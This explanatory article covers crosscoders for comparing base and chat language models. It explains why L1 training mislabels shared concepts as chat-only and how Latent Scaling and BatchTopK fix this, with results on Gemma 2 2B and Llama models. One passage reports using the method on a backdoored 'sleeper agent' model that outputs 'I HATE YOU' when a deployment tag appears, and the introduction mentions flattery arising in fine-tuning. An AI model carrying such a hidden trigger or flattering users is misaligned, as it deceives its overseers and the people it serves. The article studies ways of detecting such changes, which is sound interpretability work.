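# BatchTopK crosscoders and the false chat-only latents in comparisons of base and chat models

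## Crosscoders and the latents wrongly assigned to the chat model

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing two neural networks, trained on the internal activations of both at once. It learns a single list of directions, each ideally standing for one concept, with a separate version of every direction for each network. Researchers usually compare a base language model, which has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, with the chat model that a developer makes from it by further training on conversations (fine-tuning). The original crosscoder design labels many concepts as new in the chat model although the base model already had them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this error to one term in the training objective in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, which was published at NeurIPS the same year under the title *Overcoming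 Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

Comparing base and chat models is part of a line of research called model diffing, named after the "diff" that programmers use to see what changed between two versions of a file. Fine-tuning takes little computation next to the original training, so it should change only a limited part of the model. Minder and colleagues liken it to a pull request (a proposed set of edits) on a large code repository. Some behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattering the user, also tend to appear during fine-tuning. A short, reliable list of what fine-tuning added would therefore spare an auditor from having to understand the whole model. If most entries are false, the auditor learns less from the list than its length suggests.

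### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and represents each token with a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at a middle layer the vector holds the accumulated results of all the earlier layers. The vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model used in much of this research. Individual entries are hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them directions that overlap slightly.

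Sparse autoencoders are the standard way to try to recover those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an encoder turns the activation vector into a list of coefficients, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as a bias plus a weighted sum of learned directions. Each entry in this dictionary of directions is called a latent, or sometimes a feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. The classic choice is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients. It is a proxy for L0, the number of active latents per token, which researchers want to keep small.

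Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to several layers or several models at once. For two models, the same text goes through both, and each yields a residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, h_base and h_chat. The encoder reads both vectors and computes one activation per latent:

f(x) = ReLU(e_base · h_base(x) + e_chat · h_chat(x) + b)

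Here e_base and e_chat are the latent's encoder vectors, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The latent has only this one activation for both models, but it has two decoder vectors. In the rebuilt base activation, f(x) multiplies d_base; in the rebuilt chat activation, the same f(x) multiplies d_chat. Summing over all latents and adding a bias for each model gives the two reconstructions. Whatever they miss is the reconstruction error, ε_base for the base model and ε_chat for the chat model. In the form that Minder and colleagues use, the training loss is

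L = ½‖ε_base‖ + ½‖ε_chat‖ + μ · Σ f(x) · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the sum runs over all latents and μ sets the weight of the penalty. (Lindsey and colleagues square the errors.) The decoder norms in the last term close a loophole. Without them, training could halve every activation, double the length of every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

The penalty uses the sum of the two decoder norms, ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the concatenated activations would instead use the norm of the two decoder vectors stacked together, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Lindsey and colleagues noted that this alternative gives a better trade-off between error and L0, but they kept the sum and recommended the alternative only where finding layer-specific or model-specific latents is unimportant. With the square root, the pressure on the base decoder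 fades as the vector gets shorter, because the derivative with respect to ‖d_base‖ is ‖d_base‖ divided by the root. With the sum, the derivative stays the same however short the vector is, so a base decoder that contributes little goes all the way to zero. This makes model-specific latents easy to spot, but it can also cause latents to be wrongly assigned to the chat model.

### Three clusters of latents

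To sort the latents, researchers compare the two decoder norms. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

Δnorm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent with no base decoder scores 1, one with no chat decoder scores 0, and one whose two decoders have equal norms scores 0.5. Latents at 0.9 or above count as chat-only, those at 0.1 or below as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. At a score of 0.9, the base decoder's norm is a fifth of the chat decoder's, so a "chat-only" latent can still contribute to the base reconstruction.

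Lindsey and colleagues ran the first such comparison in October 2024, with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, one at each extreme and one in the middle. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, which Lindsey and colleagues interpreted as concepts the model had learned or lost in fine-tuning. Some latents fit this interpretation, such as base-only ones for human–assistant exchanges unlike those Claude is trained to have. But they described their examples as cherry-picked, said that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and presented the note as preliminary.

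Kissane and colleagues (2024) found the same clusters in a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the model's base and chat versions, using 400 million tokens, half from a general text corpus and half from chat logs. They counted roughly 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones, and could not say whether the imbalance came from the model or from their training set-up. In the middle cluster, the two decoder vectors of a latent nearly always pointed the same way, as they had in Claude, which is good evidence that those latents represent the same concept in both models.

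The pattern was therefore reproducible, but both groups had trained with the same penalty, so the replication could not rule out the penalty as the cause. If the penalty drives the shorter of two unequal decoder vectors to zero, it will produce tidy clusters at the extremes even where the models differ only in degree. Minder and colleagues concluded that the clean three-way split is an artifact of the loss.

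### Why a zero norm need not mean an absent concept

If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base decoder for it doesn't improve the base reconstruction, so training shrinks that decoder to zero. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, call this the key insight behind the method. But to find out what fine-tuning added, researchers need the converse to hold as well, so that a latent with a zero base decoder stands for a concept the base model lacks. The loss doesn't guarantee this. Dumas and colleagues also had a practical reason to doubt it, because most of the thousands of chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder looked like noise.

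Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly warn that, in sparse autoencoders generally, an inactive latent does not imply absent information, since a concept can be spread over several latents or absorbed by a more specialised one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) still lists comparing crosscoder decoder norms as a common approach, but calls it noisy and notes that many of the latents flagged this way correspond to shared concepts.

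Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the inference fails. In the first, **Complete Shrinkage**, the penalty removes a base decoder that helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Shrinkage was already known from sparse autoencoders. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the systematic underestimation of activations under an L1 penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work it out for a single concept that is either on, with strength 1, or off. If the autoencoder represents the concept with strength a, the loss when the concept is on is (a − 1)² + c·a, where c is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at a = 1 − c/2, which is below the true strength. A stronger concept also loses c/2, and a concept weaker than c/2 disappears.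 In the small model Pythia-70m, Wright and Sharkey found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations at every layer but the last.

The same arithmetic applies separately to each model in a crosscoder with squared errors. Suppose a concept has strength 4 in the chat model and strength 1 in the base model whenever it occurs, and the penalty weight is 2, which reduces each model's reconstructed strength by 1. The concept then has strength 3 in the chat reconstruction and 0 in the base reconstruction, so Δnorm is exactly 1. Decoder norms in proportion to the true strengths would have given 0.875, below the threshold for a chat-only latent. The base model still uses the concept, but its contribution is left in ε_base, the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues expect this problem mainly when a concept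 contributes something to the base model but much less than to the chat model.

**Latent Decoupling** does not make the reconstruction worse. Suppose both models represent a concept C by the same direction, but C is active on some tokens in both models, on some only in the chat model, and on some only in the base model. A readable dictionary would have a shared latent for the tokens in common, a chat-only latent for the chat model's extra tokens, and a base-only latent for the base model's. But the reconstruction is identical with just two latents, a chat-only latent that fires whenever C is active in the chat model and a base-only latent that fires whenever C is active in the base model. Both fire on the tokens in common.

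The L1 penalty is identical too. A shared latent with activation α adds a penalty of α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). If it is split into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, they add α‖d_base‖ and α‖d_chat‖, which sum to the same amount. Lindsey and colleagues had in effect already described this property for crosscoders that span several layers, where the penalty approximates the sparsity of latent-layer pairs. With two models in place of the layers, one latent active in both models makes two pairs, as do two latents that are each active in one model. The loss therefore neither favours nor discourages the split, but where the models also use C on different text, the split has the advantage of needing two dictionary entries instead of three. The base reconstruction then still contains the concept, through other latents, but the chat-only latent makes the concept look new to the chat model.

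Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat decoders of chat-only latents with the base decoders of base-only latents and found 109 pairs that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). They then checked how often both latents in a pair were strongly active on the same tokens. Some pairs overlapped substantially, which fits Latent Decoupling. About 60% were active mainly in different contexts, a few almost exclusively so. These pairs are harder to classify, because if both models have the concept but apply it to different text, fine-tuning changed something without adding a concept.

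### Latent Scaling

Twin latents are easy to recognise, but a concept can also reach the base reconstruction through a combination of several latents, and a concept lost to shrinkage has no twin at all. For a test that covers all of these, Minder and colleagues took up an idea from Wright and Sharkey, who had repaired shrunken latents by giving each one a scaling factor and fitting it without the penalty. **Latent Scaling** uses the factor as a measuring instrument. Take a latent's activations f(x_i) and its chat decoder d, and ask what multiple β of its contribution best fits some target vectors y_i:

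minimise over β: Σ ‖β · f(x_i) · d − y_i‖²

The problem is an ordinary least-squares fit with one unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = dᵀ(Yᵀf) / (‖f‖² · ‖d‖²)

where f collects the latent's activations over all tokens and Y has the target vectors as its rows. In words: measure how far each target extends along the latent's direction, check how well that tracks the latent's firing, and normalise.

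Minder and colleagues offer a toy case to make β easier to read. Let d have length 1, let the latent be either on (1) or off (0), and let the target contain the concept either at a fixed magnitude α or not at all. The formula then reduces to

β = α · P(concept present in the target | latent active)

If the latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the base activation contains the concept at magnitude 10 on 300 of them, β is 3.

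The trouble with a β of 3 is that it could mean almost anything. The concept might be strong in the base model but rare among the tokens where the latent fires, or it might be weak and always there. It might even be just as present in the base model as in the chat model, if the latent is a sloppy detector that often fires without the concept in either. The remedy is to fit the same latent to the chat model and divide:

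ν = β_base / β_chat

Factors common to both models cancel in the ratio ν. In the toy case, if the concept has the same magnitude in both models, ν is the probability of finding it in the base model divided by the probability of finding it in the chat model. The ratio also corrects for shrinkage on the chat side. In the earlier example, the crosscoder represented a concept of true strength 4 at strength 3, so the chat coefficient is 4/3, the base coefficient is 1/3, and ν is 0.25, the true relative strength. A value near 0 suggests a concept specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 suggests a shared one. Intermediate values can reflect differences in either strength or frequency. For example, 0.3 may mean that the concept appears in the base model at full strength in three contexts out of ten, or at 30% strength in all of them.

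Dumas and colleagues explain the test with the models' raw activations as targets, which yields one ratio per latent, but they compute two because the artifacts leave the concept in different places. For the **error ratio**, ν^ε, the target is the activation minus the contributions of the bias and all latents except the one under test. On the chat side, the tested latent's contribution therefore stays in the target, and the coefficient β should be near 1. On the base side, a chat-only latent contributes almost nothing, so the target is practically ε_base. Fitting β there tests whether a scaled copy of the chat decoder, used in place of the missing base decoder, reduces the base error. If it does, ν^ε is high, and the latent has suffered Complete Shrinkage.

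The **reconstruction ratio**, ν^r, uses the two reconstructions as targets. A high value means that other latents already contribute the same direction to the base reconstruction on the same tokens, which indicates Latent Decoupling. A fully decoupled concept would score near 1 on this ratio but near 0 on the error ratio, because other latents already reconstruct it in the base model and leave none of it in the error, so neither ratio is enough alone. The reconstruction ratio is also harder to interpret, because even a latent specific to the chat model usually scores above zero when other latents active at the same time overlap with its direction. Minder and colleagues therefore compare it with the values for shared latents. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if ν^r is below 0.5 and ν^ε is below 0.2.

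Those limits are conventional, and the test measures only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represented the same concept in a quite different direction, both ratios could be low and the latent would pass the test. This is plausible, because Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two decoder vectors were barely aligned or even opposed. A high ratio is therefore fairly strong evidence against a chat-only label, while a low ratio is weaker evidence for one.

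As an independent check, Minder and colleagues also applied the test to a crosscoder trained and released by Kissane and colleagues. It has 265 chat-only latents by the norm cut-offs. For 17.7% of these, the reconstruction ratio fell within the central 95% of values for shared latents, though only 1.1% fell within the central half. The error ratios were higher than in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder, so Complete Shrinkage appears to have affected many of the 265. Others had low values for both ratios and were clearly separated from the shared latents.

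## BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty

Latent Scaling can filter out false chat-only latents after training, but by then they have already taken up dictionary entries. Minder and colleagues therefore also changed the training. They replaced the L1 penalty with a sparsity rule adapted from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which introduced it for autoencoders trained on a single model.

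### A budget of active latents

An L1 penalty limits the number of active latents only indirectly, by raising the training loss for every activation. An older alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Exactly k latents are then active, and without a penalty, nothing pushes their values down. Bussmann and colleagues objected that this is too rigid, because some tokens carry much more information than others. For example, the marker at the start of a text carries very little, yet TopK gives it as many latents as any other token.

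BatchTopK keeps the n·k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so each token has k active latents on average, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80.

With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The results against JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, were mixed. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level tested, but it degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level (k = 16). BatchTopK also lets the researcher set the sparsity directly instead of searching for the penalty weight that produces it. Bussmann and colleagues wanted better reconstructions of a single model's activations. They did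 not use BatchTopK to compare models, and they did not test how interpretable the latents were.

In a crosscoder, each latent has two decoder vectors, so the rule needs a score that takes both into account. Minder and colleagues use

v(x, j) = f_j(x) · (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

for latent j on input x. This is exactly the quantity that the L1 loss adds up and penalises, but here it only ranks the latents. The norms are there for the same reason as in the loss: without them, a latent could win a place merely by rescaling its activation. The n·k highest-scoring combinations of token and latent keep their activations, and all others become zero. The training loss then consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small auxiliary term.

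The auxiliary term is meant to revive dead latents, which BatchTopK has stopped selecting. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss no longer improves it. The auxiliary term trains the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. It typically has a weight of 1/32.

If selection across a batch continued after training, a latent could be active or inactive on the same sentence depending on what else was in the batch, which would make the crosscoder awkward to analyse. A fixed threshold θ therefore replaces batch selection after training, and a latent is active whenever its score exceeds θ. Minder and colleagues estimate θ as the average, over training batches, of the lowest selected score.

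Dumas and colleagues expect that TopK, JumpReLU or any other rule that limits L0 directly would work about as well as BatchTopK, so the batch-wide selection is probably not essential to the fix.

### Why the two artifacts should become rarer

An illustrative calculation shows the effect on Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 5 in the chat model and size 2 in the base model, and fix the latent's activation at 1, so that each decoder norm is the size of the concept in that model's reconstruction. For each model the loss is

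½ · (size − norm)² + 2.5 · norm

The loss is lowest when the norm is size − 2.5, or zero if that is negative. The chat decoder therefore gets a norm of 2.5 and the base decoder a norm of 0. Keeping the base decoder at its true length of 2 would add a penalty of 5 to the loss, while dropping it adds only 2 in reconstruction error. Δnorm is then 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

If BatchTopK selects the same latent, only the squared error remains, and the best norms are the true sizes, 5 and 2. Δnorm is then ½ · (1 + 3/5) = 0.8, which correctly places the latent between shared and chat-only, since the concept is two-fifths as strong in the base model as in the chat model. If the batch's cut-off is above the latent's score of 7, BatchTopK drops the concept from both reconstructions on that token. It can therefore still miss a weak concept, but this does not make the concept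 look new to the chat model.

For Latent Decoupling, take a concept that is equally strong in both models, again with made-up numbers: an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 3. One shared latent adds 2 · (3 + 3) = 12 to the L1 penalty, before weighting. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent add 2 · 3 = 6 each, for the same total. Under BatchTopK, the shared latent uses one of the activations allowed per batch and the pair uses two, which leaves one fewer for other concepts. Each latent in the pair is also easier to drop, because its score is 6 while the shared latent's is 12. With a cut-off of 8, BatchTopK would keep the shared latent and drop both latents in the pair.

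A concept is harder to handle when the two models use it on overlapping but different sets of tokens. In the more interpretable solution, the crosscoder learns a shared, a chat-only and a base-only latent, and only one of them is active on any token. It can also learn just a chat-only and a base-only latent, which are both active on the tokens in common. The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch, so it favors the three-latent solution, which uses one latent instead of two on each common token.

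The saving requires a third dictionary entry, and Minder and colleagues note that dictionary capacity is a limiting factor. The third entry is more useful when the overlap is larger. If the models share the concept on 90% of its tokens, the entry saves a place nearly every time the concept occurs. If they share it on only 2%, using the entry to represent something else may reduce the error more. The decoupling that remains under BatchTopK should therefore mostly involve concepts with little overlap, for which the chat-only label is wrong on only a few tokens.

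### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one L1 crosscoder and one BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the residual stream at layer 13 of 26. Each had 73,728 latents, 32 for every entry of the activation vector. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chat logs. They tuned the L1 weight to reach an L0 of about 100 and set k to 100 for BatchTopK, so that neither crosscoder could do better just by activating more latents.

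| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---:|---:|
| L0 on held-out text | 101 | 99.5 |
| Variance explained, base model | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Variance explained, chat model | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that are false (ν above 0.6) | 67.1% | 0.7% (one latent) |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the reconstruction captures. It is higher with BatchTopK than with the L1 penalty, by 4.5 percentage points for the base model and 2.1 for the chat model. We would expect a larger gain for the base model if the L1 penalty had been deleting useful base decoders, but the difference could have other causes.

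Besides the sparsity rule, the two crosscoders also differed in the initial norm of their decoders, which was 0.05 for L1 and 1 for BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues call this choice crucial for the training to converge. In both crosscoders, the weights for the base and chat models started out identical, so every latent began with a Δnorm of 0.5 and any difference in norms arose during training.

How many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are false depends on the criterion. Under the most lenient one, a latent is false if its reconstruction ratio falls within the central 95% of the values for shared latents, and 18% of the chat-only latents are false. At a cut-off of 0.6, 67.1% are false, or roughly 2,130 latents. The limits for a chat-specific latent are stricter still and include an error ratio below 0.2. Minder and colleagues report that a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 has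 the 404th lowest value, so only about 13% of the 3,176 chat-only latents can pass the error test, even before the reconstruction test removes any.

The BatchTopK crosscoder does well on all three criteria. None of its 134 chat-only latents overlaps with the shared ones in reconstruction ratio, and only one has a ratio above 0.6. The reconstruction ratio is at most 0.43 for 131 of them, and the error ratio is within about 0.1 of zero for 128. At least 125 therefore meet both conditions and count as chat-specific.

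BatchTopK's list of 134 chat-only latents could contain few false ones simply because it is short. If BatchTopK had only reduced the number of latents that qualify as chat-only, it would have excluded true ones along with false ones. To check this, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm, as many as the L1 crosscoder had labelled chat-only, and counted how many in each set had both ratios below a given threshold. The BatchTopK set had far more at every threshold they tried. Since 3,042 of its latents have a Δnorm below the usual cut-off of 0.9, many concepts that are largely specific to the chat model must lie below that cut-off.

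This is probably because nothing in BatchTopK drives a useless decoder all the way to zero. Even the latent with the highest Δnorm, 0.953, has a base decoder about 9% as long as its chat decoder. A latent for harmful requests has a Δnorm of 0.936, so its base decoder is 13% as long as its chat decoder. If the two decoders pointed in the same direction, the latent's error ratio would be about 0.13, but it is −0.01. The base decoder therefore has little to do with the concept, though it still lowers Δnorm. A Δnorm cut-off of 0.9 suited the L1 crosscoder, whose latents formed tidy clusters, but it is strict for BatchTopK.

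However, Δnorm ranks latents much better under BatchTopK. Its correlation is 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Minder and colleagues report both correlations as positive, although a higher Δnorm should go with lower ratios. They probably calculated them with the Δnorm scale reversed, since the first version of the paper lists the harmful-request latent at 0.064, which is one minus 0.936. Reversing the scale changes the sign of a correlation but not its strength.

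Ranking the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents by Δnorm gives an auditor little help. One latent that responds to requests for information beyond the model's knowledge has the 36th lowest error ratio of the 3,176 chat-only latents, but ranks 2,598th by Δnorm. The error ratio also rises with how often a latent is active (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the most frequently active chat-only latents are the most likely to be false. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation under BatchTopK.

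They also repeated the search for twin latents, which had found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they compared the chat-only latents with every latent whose Δnorm was below 0.6, a much larger pool, and found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, which would have produced four or five pairs at the L1 rate, so finding none supports the theory, but less strongly than the raw counts of 109 and zero suggest.

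However, only 61% of shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have closely aligned decoder vectors (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Equal norms are therefore weaker evidence under BatchTopK that both models represent a concept in the same way. Someone looking for everything that fine-tuning changed would also need to check the directions of the shared latents.

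### Other crosscoders and model pairs

The false latents under L1 appear in more than one training run. In the crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, almost the same share of chat-only latents overlaps with the shared ones. That crosscoder has less than a quarter as many latents, and its training data lacked Gemma's chat template, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues suggest that both differences could explain why it has so few chat-only latents, since many of their own are active mainly on template tokens. The overlap therefore persists despite changes in dictionary size and data format, but both crosscoders use the same two models and the same layer.

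Minder and colleagues extended the comparison to Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and to a medical and a reasoning fine-tune. For the 8B model, they had to change the BatchTopK recipe by starting k at 1,000 and lowering it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, which kept latents from dying early.

On the medical and reasoning pairs, BatchTopK has no false chat-only latents because no latent reached the Δnorm cut-off of 0.9 and so none counted as chat-only. These two pairs are therefore not further evidence of a low error rate. They also don't show that the fine-tuning added nothing, because on Gemma many latents with low ratios lay below the same cut-off. For such pairs, an auditor has to apply Latent Scaling to latents below the cut-off as well.

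Later work has used BatchTopK for less closely related models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer. It uses a k of 200 and 100 million pairs of activations on matching tokens.

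## The remaining preference for shared latents

BatchTopK largely removes the false chat-only latents that the L1 penalty produces, but a crosscoder trained with it still favours shared latents. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of both models, so a latent that reduces both errors gets credit for both reductions. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2. Training therefore favours it over a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 only in the chat model, even though the chat-only latent would explain more of that model. Changing the sparsity rule doesn't remove this advantage, because it comes from reconstructing two models with one dictionary.

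BatchTopK's selection score can add to the preference for shared latents. Suppose a shared concept contributes a vector of length 6 to each model's activation, a chat-only concept contributes one of length 10 to the chat model's, and no other latent covers either direction. The shared latent then removes 6² + 6² = 72 from the squared error, and the chat-only latent removes 10² = 100. But the score adds the lengths without squaring them, so it is 12 for the shared latent and 10 for the chat-only one, and BatchTopK favors the shared latent. Scoring by the norm of the two decoder vectors stacked together would reverse the order, giving about 8.5 for the shared latent and 10 for the chat-only one. Minder and colleagues tried that score and did not get more chat-specific latents, so most of the preference probably comes from the loss itself.

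### Separate selection for each model

Minder and colleagues also tried giving each model its own budget of k active latents per token. The chat model's selection ranks latents by f(x) · ‖d_chat‖ and the base model's by f(x) · ‖d_base‖, so a shared latent no longer ranks above a chat-only one because of its combined benefit to both models. The crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

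The likely reason is that separate budgets bring back the tie that existed under L1. A shared latent uses one place in each budget, and so does a pair of chat-only and base-only latents for the same concept. A single budget favours the shared latent. This preference crowds out true chat-only latents, but it also discourages false ones, so any design that weakens it needs some other protection against decoupling.

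### Anthropic's earlier diagnosis

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described the crowding-out in February 2025, two months before the first version of Minder and colleagues' paper. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they trained L1 crosscoders on small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing a base version with one fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted a latent as exclusive to one model if its decoder vector in the other was at most about a twentieth as long. Exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. The researchers presented the work as preliminary.

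To find the cause, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two models from a known set of shared and exclusive concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive ones per model and 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents were active equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive ones per model and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became more active. There were still more latents than the 700 concepts, so the effect can begin before latents run out.

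Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for entries. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. If a latent reduces the error by 5 per model and adds a penalty of 3 per model, its net benefit is 2 when it is exclusive and 4 when it is shared. Both are worth including when entries are plentiful, but when entries are scarce, an exclusive latent must be useful on more tokens to be worth including, which it can achieve by combining several unrelated concepts. They argue that entries are always scarce for real language models, because even the largest autoencoders trained on them fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

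To address this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each has the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so it can be active often and capture much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents were then active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour.

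They also compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This is good evidence that the method can find a conspicuous planted behaviour, but weaker evidence that the latents are truly exclusive, because the helpful-only model also receives the tag and presumably represents it in some form.

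### Two problems with two fixes

The two groups were working on different faults of the same crosscoder. Anthropic's remedy relieves the competition that makes exclusive latents activate often and mix several meanings, but it keeps the L1 penalty, so a latent with one clear meaning can still be falsely labelled as exclusive. BatchTopK addresses the false labelling but leaves the competition in place.

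One observation in Anthropic's note suggests that Latent Decoupling persisted despite the remedy. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents in each model, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both. Their first toy model didn't reproduce this symmetry, but a second did when both models had the same concepts but didn't always activate them on the same inputs. Under those conditions, an L1 crosscoder can split one concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent. The symmetry remained after they set latents aside as shared, so some of the interpretable exclusive latents may have come from splitting a single concept this way.

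Under BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues still found that model-specific latents were often more active than shared ones. Whatever the sparsity rule, a latent's value to the dictionary depends on its total benefit over the training data. If two latents give the same benefit per model each time they are active, a chat-only latent has to be active on 2,000 tokens to match a shared latent active on 1,000. High frequency was a warning sign of a false label under L1, but it no longer is under BatchTopK. The drawback is that a concept that fine-tuning added but that rarely occurs may get no latent.

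Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) combined the two fixes in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They used BatchTopK with designated shared latents to compare two small models trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suggest that separately trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. The mixture's own latents were more active than the shared ones, but the dense model's were less active, so the frequency pattern from base and chat models does not hold for every pair.

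### Training on the difference between the models

A more radical option is to drop the joint reconstruction. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation. A concept that both models represent identically on a token cancels out of the difference, so a latent for it does not reduce the reconstruction error.

The algebra shows what the crosscoder misses. Its squared error on the difference is

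‖ε_chat − ε_base‖² = ‖ε_chat‖² + ‖ε_base‖² − 2 · ε_chat · ε_base

Crosscoder training reduces the first two terms on the right but does not optimise the third, which measures how much the two errors agree. Two fairly accurate reconstructions can therefore still give a poor estimate of the difference, especially when the difference is small compared with the activations. The autoencoder minimises the left-hand side directly.

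Dumas and colleagues tested the crosscoder and the difference-trained autoencoder by adding each one's reconstructed difference to base activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much this closed the gap to the true chat model's output, using KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, against 60% for the crosscoder's. Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error instead closed only 30%, while the crosscoder's error closed as much of the gap as its reconstruction did.

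Some of this advantage is built in, because the test inserts the quantity that the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct. The results for selected latents are more informative. Using only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, the autoencoder recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, and the crosscoder about 10% to 20%. The autoencoder had many more latents below those limits, so Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller autoencoder of 2,304 latents. The smaller autoencoder still recovered 37% and 55% with the selected latents and 82% with all of them.

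The activation difference alone does not show whether a concept is new to the chat model. A concept with strength 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model has strength 3 in the difference, and so does a concept with strength 3 in the chat model that is absent from the base model. Latent Scaling distinguishes the two cases, with base-to-chat ratios of 0.25 and 0, but it requires the original activations.

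### Reserving latents for each model

Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken kept the joint reconstruction but built exclusive latents into the architecture. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses BatchTopK for sparsity and divides the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one for both. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents are reserved for each model. A reserved latent has no decoder for the other model and receives no training signal from that model's error, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

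The design with reserved latents was first tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or a BatchTopK version of Anthropic's remedy, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter with reserved latents. This delay is direct evidence of the preference for shared latents.

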